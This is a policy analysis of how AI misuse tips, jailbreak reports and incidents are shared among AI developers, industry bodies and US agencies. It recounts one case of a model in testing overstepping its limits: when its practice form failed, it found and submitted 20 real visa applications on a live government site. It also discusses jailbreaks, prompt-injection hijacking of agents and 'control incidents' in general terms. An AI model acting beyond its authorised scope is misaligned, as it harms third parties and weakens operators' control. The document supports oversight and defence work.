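OpenAI has continued to publish reports on the people it bans. Of its 2026 reports, the February one credits an outsider most clearly. In it, OpenAI writes that it began investigating an operation it calls "No Bell" after "a lead from Meta". A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles and posts about African politics. Some appeared on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets, and others on real news sites under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist.

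Meta could see who managed the pages, and OpenAI could see the user's prompts, which included instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. Meta banned the pages and OpenAI banned the account. The user had also tried Google's Gemini, so Google had reason to want the same information.

OpenAI describes six other operations in that report without crediting anyone outside the company for a lead. One of them used fake law firms to cheat people who had already lost money to fraud. The FBI and a law firm that the scammers impersonated had both publicly warned about it. OpenAI cites the warnings but doesn't say whether they prompted its investigation.

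OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, credits no outside tip for either of its two cases. In one of them, X had apparently suspended a group of related accounts independently of OpenAI, so the two companies may have each spent time investigating the same network. In August, OpenAI described a Russian campaign that it found after looking into AI-generated posts on social media.

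In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on a Russian front organisation in Latin America and a set of invented Iranian journalists. OpenAI also shared information about both cases with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

A developer may have received an outside tip even if its report credits no one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) acknowledges in general terms that the company's investigations benefit greatly from its peers' work. Some sources probably ask for anonymity, and a company looks better if it seems to have caught the attacker by itself, so readers can't tell from these reports how much developers depend on outsiders.

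A developer can miss a lot without outside help. OpenAI banned a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT and a fake dating agency to defraud Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not check those figures, though a bank or the police might have been able to. OpenAI also had copies of the scammers' status reports on individual victims, but it doesn't say whether it tried to warn any of the victims.

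Closing an account also doesn't necessarily stop an operation. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from this user described running Chinese open-weight models locally, where no developer could have intervened.

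### Whether misuse tips need an embargo or a public record

The embargo in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is meant to last until customers can protect themselves, but customers have nothing to install when a developer closes an attacker's account. Secrecy in a misuse case keeps the attacker from learning that someone has noticed him. It lasts only until the developer acts, because a banned user can infer that he was detected.

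A fixed deadline would therefore make little sense. CERT/CC's usual 45 days would be far too long if a criminal were extorting a hospital, yet investigators tracing a large network might need more time. The handling of Microsoft's lawsuit is a better model. Microsoft filed it under seal in December 2024 and the court unsealed it in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The secrecy presumably kept the defendants from moving their website before Microsoft could seize it. Senders can use the Traffic Light Protocol's colour labels to limit who sees tips that never reach a court.

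The lack of a public record is harder to defend, though there are reasons for it. A CVE entry helps everyone who runs the affected software, while a closed account concerns few people besides its owner and the next AI company he tries. That company can receive a private warning, and some developers have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A public entry could also accuse the wrong person. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which draws on press coverage, has an entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry correctly identifies the program as research that caused no harm, but one written a week earlier could not have done so.

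Without a common record, it is hard to tell whether two reports concern the same people. Microsoft lists Storm-2139 elsewhere as "FizzDogg" and used a third name in its original lawsuit. Different companies call the same group Forest Blizzard, APT28 or Fancy Bear. The CVE Program assigns agreed numbers to vulnerabilities, but nobody does this for attackers. It would be difficult because groups, unlike software bugs, change their members and tools.

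An analyst who reports misuse also has little power over a developer that doesn't act on the tip. Publishing the tip to put pressure on the developer would warn the attacker, whereas Johnny Yu could publish the Delinea flaw and expect a patch. OpenAI promised in 2024 to inform the public about state-linked misuse "when warranted", which OpenAI itself decides.

Developers could fix much of this without publishing each tip. They could acknowledge every credible tip, tell the sender what came of it, and publish yearly totals of how many they received, how many proved correct and how quickly they acted. The totals could mislead, because a company that receives many vague tips would look slow. Developers could also add dates to the cases they already write up. For example, OpenAI could give the day it received Meta's lead on "No Bell" and the day it banned the account. The operator would learn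 almost nothing from these dates because the account is already gone.

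## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share information

OpenAI learned about "No Bell" because another company chose to tell it. Companies also need to tell each other about jailbreaks that work on several of their models. In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body they all belong to.

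Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. It is a small organisation, with $3 million in operating revenue in its 2025 financial year and a board made up of one executive from each member company, according to its *Annual Report*. It had already helped members warn each other before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Anthropic was making those jailbreaks public anyway, whereas the agreement lets members share information they would rather keep private.

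### What members may share and how they may use it

Members may share three kinds of information. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so the use of stolen keys in the Storm-2139 case would probably qualify. Someone using an ordinary account to write propaganda, as in "No Bell", fits this definition less clearly. "Capabilities of concern" are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

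The Forum deliberately limited the agreement to major risks to national security and public safety. A report that a model discriminates against some group would almost certainly fall outside it. A jailbreak that produces only insults might too, even though jailbreaks are on the list.

A company that receives information may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The right-hand column below shows how each purpose could apply to a jailbreak.

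| Permitted use | What a company might do with a rival's jailbreak report |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Profile the attackers who use the method |
| Safe development of models | Create training examples that teach its model to refuse |
| Incident response | Plan for an attack that relies on the method |
| Model evaluations | Add the method to its safety tests |
| Safeguards | Adjust its filters to block the method |
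| Safety research | Study why the method works |
| Safety guidance development | Revise its internal safety policies |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Set up alerts for similar prompts |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own products for the same weakness |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that the Forum's legal and technical infrastructure keeps the exchange confidential, protects intellectual property and ensures compliance with competition law, but it doesn't explain how. The limits on use probably provide much of this protection, because they forbid a company to use a rival's safety information to improve its own products.

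Those limits are easiest to respect for information about jailbreaks, which has few commercial uses. Information about capabilities of concern is more commercially sensitive. If Anthropic warns Google that an unreleased model can carry out a new kind of cyberattack, Google also learns how advanced Anthropic's models are. Google's engineers can promise not to use that knowledge commercially, but they can't forget it, and Anthropic would struggle to prove a breach.

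### Following one jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that extracts instructions for a biological weapon from models made by OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, but reports it only to OpenAI.

Her report may never reach anyone outside OpenAI. She can't submit the jailbreak to the Forum herself, because only member companies take part in the agreement. If she reported it through OpenAI's private biology programme, her non-disclosure agreement may also keep her from warning Google and SpaceXAI, which makes it more important that OpenAI warns them.

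OpenAI's staff then have to notice that other companies have the same problem. If the researcher tested only ChatGPT, the staff would need to try the prompt on rival models or guess that it works on them too.

Even if OpenAI knows about the jailbreak, it doesn't have to share it, because the agreement is voluntary. It has some reason to, since it would like Google to share its own findings in return. But sharing takes staff time, reveals a weakness in OpenAI's product and mainly helps a competitor. OpenAI might also want to fix its own model first, which could take months.

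If OpenAI shares the prompt, Google may use it for the nine purposes. Nothing in the Forum's public descriptions requires Google to fix the flaw, set a deadline or tell OpenAI what it did. Google could decide that the problem isn't serious and do nothing.

SpaceXAI isn't a member, so it doesn't receive the warning through the Forum. Google probably can't pass the warning on, because none of the nine uses covers telling anyone else. OpenAI could still contact SpaceXAI directly, since it got the report from the researcher and not through the Forum. But the agreement gives it no particular reason to do so.

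The researcher has no standing in this process. The Forum's documents don't mention acknowledging, crediting or paying an outside finder, or telling her whether a member shared her work. She can't ask for it to be shared or appeal if it isn't. Johnny Yu could publish his findings when Delinea ignored him, but if this researcher published hers, she would be spreading the weapon instructions she was trying to suppress.

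In April 2025, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that affected eight companies. Five were Forum members, including Microsoft, which CERT/CC may never have notified. The Forum had announced the agreement four weeks before the note appeared, so another member could have warned Microsoft, if CERT/CC's embargo allowed it and the jailbreaks were serious enough to fall under the agreement. There is no public record of whether any member did. The agreement couldn't help DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X, which were outside the Forum, but CERT/CC notified all three.

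### Competition law

Competition law, or antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals from fixing prices or agreeing to limit production. Sharing sensitive information can help them do either, so company lawyers worry about it even when the purpose is safety. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this worry may deter AI companies from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good.

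There is some evidence that antitrust concerns limit what Forum members share. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified to Congress about adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. He said Forum members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to discussing even how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published by Just Security, cites his remarks and argues that fear of antitrust law is now a central reason AI companies don't work together more. A security researcher who notices that a flaw affects a competitor can't simply call a counterpart there, because the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to give general permission. The lawyers have to review each request, which takes time, and busy researchers may not bother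 to ask.

According to the article, commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. These are hard to separate from legal caution, because it is more comfortable for a company to cite its lawyers' advice than to admit it doesn't want to help a competitor. Meserole's testimony is better evidence than most because he works for all six companies, but that also gives him little incentive to blame their rivalry.

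US regulators addressed a similar fear in 2014, when they announced that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". A 2015 law then exempted certain exchanges about conventional cyber threats from antitrust law, but according to Just Security, it doesn't cover the newer risks from AI. In late 2024 the regulators also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left company lawyers with less to rely on. The argument over whether a jailbreak is a security vulnerability may matter here too, because a company that calls it a content problem would find it harder to claim the 2015 exemption.

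The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would create an exemption for two or more companies that exchange information about listed AI security risks in good faith and for that purpose alone. The recipient would have to use the information for security and maintain internal controls against other uses, much as the Forum's agreement restricts its members. The list includes AI that substantially helps someone develop a biological or cyber weapon, so it would probably cover the researcher's jailbreak. The list would not cover most cases of bias or misinformation.

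The bill might reassure lawyers less than its supporters hope. The exemption is a defence that a company would raise after being sued, and the company would have to prove its good faith. The exemption would also protect agreements to delay a model's release if the companies notified the Justice Department first, and such agreements are much more controversial than sharing a jailbreak. Just Security's article strongly supports the bill, but it was written by people who had advised the bill's sponsors on it.

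The controversy grew in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development and for the government to help them cooperate legally. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI company Cohere, called the idea "a cartel by another name." *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports both comments. Soon afterwards, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to a slowdown, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

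These objections concern companies that limit their output or write rules for smaller competitors, and forwarding a dangerous prompt does neither. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said he didn't expect to need a waiver for safety cooperation, and pointed out that airlines may already share sensitive safety information. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The Forum's members say they have exchanged jailbreaks for a year within the law, which supports Lehane and Miller on that kind of sharing. The legal risk seems much greater for joint action against distillation, which could involve companies agreeing on which customers to refuse.

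### What the Forum says its members have exchanged

In its February 2026 update, the Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including "security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories". The Forum said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. According to the May 2026 brief, the shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms."

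The word "repositories" suggests that companies share collections of jailbreaks, which would be useful for training and testing models. The Forum doesn't say whether members also send urgent warnings about newly discovered jailbreaks.

Other accounts add little. The annual report has one page on information sharing, which mostly repeats the three categories. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the written version of his June statement to Congress, Meserole (2026) describes the agreement as a success and as a "side agreement" that all members have joined. He asked lawmakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones and to value useful signals over volume. None of these documents gives the number of reports members have shared or their response times, or describes a single case from beginning to end.

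The most specific example is in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Citing unnamed sources, the April 2026 article reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Meserole later testified that members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it, which fits the report but suggests that its headline is too strong. Meserole argues that distillation endangers the public because the copies lack the original model's safeguards. But this is also where cooperation most clearly benefits the companies, since distillation lets competitors copy their products cheaply. The example is therefore little evidence of whether a company would make an effort to help fix another company's jailbreak problem.

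In February, the Forum announced a pilot to include non-members, beginning with other leading AI developers, and it was still working on this in May. As of early September, its *Publications* page listed nothing to suggest that the pilot had started. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a separate safety standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It is unclear whether that body would share information about flaws.

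### Judging a closed club

Outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement works. Six companies decide what to share, an organisation they control reports that the results are good, and nobody else sees the evidence. The Forum's public statements would look much the same whether the agreement prevented serious harm every week or produced only occasional files that nobody read.

Secrecy has a purpose. The May brief argues that companies share less when they fear that sharing will lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A published list of recent jailbreaks would also help attackers. An attacker who learned only that one company had warned the others about a biological jailbreak on a particular day might infer that a working method exists.

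These are good reasons to keep individual reports private, but they hardly apply to yearly totals. The Forum could publish how many flaws members shared, how many led a recipient to change something, and how long those changes typically took after the flaw was shared. It could also publish how many of the flaws came from outside finders, who currently don't know whether reporting to one member is enough. The number of changes would be more informative than the number of flaws shared, which a company could easily inflate by submitting a thousand variations of one prompt. These totals would reveal less than CERT/CC does by publishing the date each company was notified, but would still give outsiders much more information than they have now.

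The companies might resist even that, since a low number would embarrass them and any number might draw a regulator's attention. But policymakers are being asked to build on this channel and to change the law partly for its benefit, so it seems reasonable for them to ask first what it has achieved.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum's May brief argues that people confuse three activities that need different rules. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and helps everyone prepare for future problems. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

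Suppose a criminal uses the researcher's jailbreak to attack a hospital. OpenAI is sharing information when it sends Google the prompt, reporting an incident when it notifies a government agency within a legal deadline, and responding when it closes the attacker's account and helps trace what he did. A company may do all three on the same day, but each involves different people, who need different information.

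The researcher's original email is a disclosure, so it fits none of these. She is not a member exchanging information, she has no system to repair, and nothing has happened yet that an authority would call an incident. The Forum's scheme leaves out disclosure, although Meserole said when announcing the agreement that "responsible disclosure is core to our mission".

The Forum concludes from this distinction that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report. If companies had to notify a regulator whenever they told other members about a worrying test result, it argues, they would "rationally limit what they share". The Forum wants companies to discuss near misses and minor problems freely, and to reserve formal reports for serious, precisely defined events. In slides for a workshop two days later, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response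 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it adds that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting."

The argument is convincing but limited. A company shouldn't face more paperwork for warning a competitor than for staying silent. But if an event is serious enough for the law to require a report, as it may be in the European Union or California, it is just as important that a company can't substitute a confidential message to five competitors. The brief doesn't argue that it should be able to. Its advice that companies subject to reporting rules should help define them deserves more suspicion, since those companies would gain from narrow definitions.

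### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Three Forum members signed it, although its third commitment covers "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", activities the Forum wants to keep separate.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting. The full declaration, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes rapid alert systems as essential. But on alerts about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They don't say who should receive an alert or set a deadline for sending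 one. The Forum's agreement is secretive, but it does have a working channel and rules for using the information shared.

The Paris Call also covers incidents more clearly than flaws. The researcher's jailbreak, which nobody has yet used to hurt anyone, would be covered only if the signatories considered it one of the Call's "material precursor signals of serious harm."

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as signatories on the day of the meeting, and noted that others could still join. The Dutch government's list a day later added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. Neither government explained the omission.

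Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI appear on both lists, while the Forum's other members, Amazon, Google and Meta, appear on neither. The United States and China are also missing, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face signed it but don't belong to the Forum. If the researcher's prompt worked on models from Google, Mistral AI and SpaceXAI, the Forum's agreement would cover Google, the Paris Call would cover Mistral AI, and neither would cover SpaceXAI.

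Under the Paris Call, governments promise whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation, which the Forum's agreement does not offer. Whistleblowers may be employees or "other relevant stakeholders", so an outside finder whose report to a company went unanswered might qualify, if a government accepted that a single jailbreak was a systemic risk.

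## The US government's voluntary sharing channels

The Paris Call doesn't name anyone to receive an alert. In the United States, people can report AI security problems to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which published a playbook on how to do so in January 2025. The White House has since ordered a new centre for sharing information about AI, created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and formed a task force that wants AI companies to report incidents. These channels are mostly voluntary, and they work better for reporting attacks on computers than for reporting chatbots that give dangerous answers.

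### What CISA's playbook covers

CISA wrote its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. The playbook drew on two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would handle an imaginary attack. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, hosted the other. CISA says about 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad took part. Its announcement quotes praise for the playbook from four companies that sell security products and from Stability AI, which mainly develops models.

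The playbook defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. The definition also covers other systems that the AI enables or creates, and information stored on any of these systems. For example, an attacker would cause an incident by stealing a copy of a model's weights or by getting a support chatbot to reveal customers' records.

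The playbook excludes AI safety and fairness. A hiring model that rejects older applicants is therefore out of scope, even if it has harmed thousands of people. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions is probably out of scope too, because the model and its data remain intact. The exclusion is sensible, since CISA's staff know how to help a company with an intruder in its network but have no particular skill in judging discrimination.

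The playbook provides checklists of useful details for reports within its scope, such as what happened, which systems it affected and what the sender has already done. Senders mark the information with a Traffic Light Protocol label to show how far CISA may pass it on. They can also have CISA share the information without naming its source, which should reassure a company that doesn't want its customers to hear about an attack from somebody else. Anonymity works less well for the largest AI developers, because there are so few of them that a description of the affected model could reveal whose it is.

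The playbook explains what CISA "may" do with a report, but it has no equivalent of CERT/CC's 45-day deadline, and a company that shares information under it does not commit to a date for a fix or for publication. The lack of deadlines makes sense for a scheme meant to persuade companies to discuss their own problems, but the scheme is much less useful to an outside finder whose report a company has ignored.

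### The PyTorch package, from report to action

One of the playbook's examples concerns PyTorch, a free software library for building and training AI models. Its maintainers release a "nightly" version for people who want the newest changes. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, some people who installed that version on Linux also received a malicious package, which copied sensitive data from their machines.

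PyTorch's maintainers learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December. In their account, they don't name the person who alerted them. They withdrew the nightly versions that relied on the package and replaced the package with one under a new name. They also contacted the security team at the Python Package Index, the public site that was distributing the malicious copy, and asked the team to delete that copy and give them control of its name.

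The maintainers also told users to uninstall the affected software and gave them a command to check whether they had it. They published the malicious file's hash and the internet addresses it used to send out data. Users of the stable version were unaffected.

This was both a vulnerability and an incident. The attacker was already using the flaw to steal files, so the usual embargo on disclosure would only have allowed more theft.

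The maintainers' account doesn't mention CISA, and they handled the central tasks themselves. A report to CISA could still have helped with the last stage, response, because the agency could have warned federal bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to block the addresses and search for the file. A hospital that used PyTorch might never have seen the maintainers' notice, but its security team would probably have read a CISA alert. No reporting channel could have shortened the first five days, before the maintainers knew anything was wrong.

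Sharing information about AI problems is often harder than in this example. The hash, addresses and dates were exact, so any recipient could search for them immediately. The attack would have worked in much the same way on a popular library unrelated to AI. If a model gives a dangerous answer in four attempts out of ten, the reporter has no hash to share.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Companies that share information with CISA or with each other have relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, a name easily confused with the agency's. The Act protects the sharing of two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures.

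A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat. The Act's list includes security vulnerabilities, methods of exploiting them, signs that someone is probing a system, and the harm an incident has caused. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filtering rule, as long as it doesn't damage other people's computers. In the PyTorch case, the hash and the addresses were indicators, and the command for checking a machine was a defensive measure.

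If a company shares this information for a cybersecurity purpose and follows the Act's rules, courts must dismiss lawsuits over the sharing. Competitors don't break antitrust law by exchanging it. The government can't release it under freedom of information law, and regulators can't use it to take action against the sender's lawful activities. The sender also keeps its legal privilege and trade secret protection.

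In return, the sender must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. This is easy with a hash but harder with a log of chatbot conversations, which may mix users' names or medical questions with the attacker's prompts. Someone has to read the log before it leaves the company.

Individual researchers can also use the Act, but it protects only the sharing of information. A researcher who broke into a system to find a flaw could still face prosecution for the break-in, so the Act does not replace a safe harbour. It also leaves contracts in force, so a participant in OpenAI's or Anthropic's private biology programme who sent her findings to CISA could still be breaking her non-disclosure agreement.

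The Act doesn't require anyone who receives an indicator to act on it. Congress wanted companies to share freely, and a duty to act on every warning would have discouraged them from accepting any. The Act therefore makes it safer for an outside finder to tell a company about a flaw, but it doesn't make the company more likely to fix it.

### Why a jailbreak may fall outside the Act

The Act seems at first to cover a report from the researcher whose prompt extracts biological weapon instructions from several companies' models. Its list of indicators includes "a method of defeating a security control", and a model's refusal to answer looks like a security control.

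But the Act defines a security control as something that protects an information system or the information on it, and a model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon protects people outside that system. Bypassing the refusal with a jailbreak doesn't disrupt the developer's servers or make its users' data less private. NVIDIA uses similar reasoning to argue against CVE identifiers for models.

The Act's definition of a threat also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Congress presumably didn't want companies to treat customers as attackers for breaking those terms. Asking a chatbot for forbidden content violates the developer's usage policy, but in many cases it may not violate anything else.

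Other safeguard bypasses fit the Act much better. If hidden text makes an AI agent forward its user's emails to a stranger, the attack threatens the confidentiality of those emails. A jailbreak that makes a model write code for breaking into hospital computers is somewhere in between. The model is unharmed, but the method could count as part of a threat to those computers.

A company's lawyers have to decide which of these descriptions applies before anyone sends the report. If they decide wrongly, the company could lose its protection from lawsuits and antitrust law. This is one reason for the Senate bill introduced in July 2026. Its antitrust exemption names biological and cyber weapons, so it wouldn't depend on whether a jailbreak endangers a computer.

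### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the 2015 Act an end date and has recently extended the Act only for short periods. In September 2026, a temporary funding bill moved the end date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal.

The main obstacle to renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries tried to bypass the dispute by asking Congress to extend the protections until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through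 defense authorization*, 2026).

As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not passed another extension. That day the House introduced a bipartisan spending bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* (Matishak, 2026). Without an extension, the Act would expire on 11 December. Paul is due to give up the committee chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, which may make a longer renewal easier.

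The Act has already lapsed several times in the past two years. A lapse doesn't forbid companies to share information, and the Act still protects what they shared earlier. But a company that finds a malicious package during a lapse has to decide whether to warn its competitors without that protection. Some companies will send the warning anyway, but others will ask their lawyers first, and the delay could matter a great deal during an attack like the one on PyTorch's users.

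### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI, the AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, would lead it. The center would share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies.

Most ISACs serve a single sector, which is a weakness when many sectors use the same few models. Suppose an attacker discovers how to make a popular model leak data, then uses the method against a bank and later a hospital. The bank may warn the ISAC for financial firms, but the hospital belongs to a different one. An AI-ISAC could connect the two cases and warn everyone who uses the model.

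The IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, objected that existing bodies could do this job. It has an interest in saying so, because a new centre would compete with it for members and attention, but the objection is still reasonable. ISACs can forward warnings to each other, and a company that already belongs to one might not want to pay for and staff a second. The PyTorch attack also suggests that many threats to AI are ordinary software problems, which the IT-ISAC's members know well.

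In February 2026, seven months after the proposal for an AI information-sharing center, the government had not settled what kind of body it wanted. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would finish, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that a draft memo on how to set up the center was circulating among government departments and that officials wanted to consider more than one option.

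Andersen also said the government wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group" later. A private body already uses the name AI-ISAC, but it is separate from the government's project.

An AI-ISAC would mostly help outside finders indirectly. ISACs serve their members, so an independent researcher would probably have to find a member willing to pass on her report. The centre might still help her by telling her which companies use the model she tested, if its members agreed to reveal that.

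### Gold Eagle

An executive order of June 2026 created Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that mainly handles vulnerabilities that AI finds in software. In July, the White House said it would formally bring together AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The group it described appears to be Gold Eagle.

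If Anthropic's model finds a bug in software that controls the pumps at hundreds of water utilities, Anthropic can tell the software's maker, but it has no list of the utilities and no working relationship with them. The clearinghouse can help the maker write a patch and can make sure the utilities hear about it. It can also notice when two AI companies have reported the same bug, so the maker doesn't investigate it twice.

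If an outsider instead finds a jailbreak in Anthropic's model, Anthropic is the vendor, not the finder. The water utilities have nothing to patch, because only Anthropic can change the model. The other companies that need to know are rival developers, whose models may have the same weakness. A clearinghouse built to pass reports of software bugs from AI companies to infrastructure operators would send this report to the wrong recipients.

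Gold Eagle can receive vulnerability reports through VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle cases. Anyone can report a software bug to CERT/CC, so outside finders should be able to report to Gold Eagle indirectly. A bug in PyTorch could qualify, because PyTorch is ordinary software even though people use it to build AI. The 2015 Act counts security vulnerabilities as threat indicators, so companies that send such bugs to the clearinghouse also have a reason to want the Act renewed.

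The June order also gave CISA the job of helping state authorities and small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools and in some cases access to leading AI models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A small hospital is unlikely to gain much from a warning about a bug if nobody there can act on it, so this work may matter as much as the clearinghouse.

### The task force and its idea of an incident

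In early October 2026, Donald Trump announced a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. Days earlier, the White House had published an executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president had praised its preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

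The task force soon responded to an incident that Anthropic disclosed. A model the company was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. The task force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

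At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force has 120 days to do its work, which would end in mid-February 2027 if counted from that meeting.

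Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The federal guidance published the next day, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is voluntary, although the warning sounds like a legal duty. NIST is the federal standards agency, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity.

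The guidance introduces the "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set. An event may count even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created an imminent or foreseeable risk of one. The AI system causes the problem in a control incident, whereas in CISA's playbook it is usually the target of an attack.

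The definition deliberately excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through text that hijacks an agent. The three federal definitions therefore cover different events, and some events fit none of them. The table applies each definition to five cases. For the 2015 Act, it shows whether the law would protect a company that shared the details.

| Event | CISA's playbook | 2015 Act | Control incident |
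|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious package steals data from PyTorch users | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attacker makes a chatbot reveal customers' records | Yes | Probably | No |
| A jailbreak produces weapon instructions | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| A hiring model discriminates against older applicants | No | No | No |
| An agent submits real visa applications during a test | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

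The October guidance therefore doesn't help the researcher with the biological jailbreak. Hoefer says the task force's interest is wider and includes jailbreaks, so Michael's process could cover her finding. But he is designing it for companies that report on themselves, so a company would have to accept her report and then decide to pass it on.

### When outsiders notice first

The guidance advises companies to create a channel for affected third parties to report control incidents, which is the one clear role it gives outsiders. It also recommends working with independent evaluators and includes separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public.

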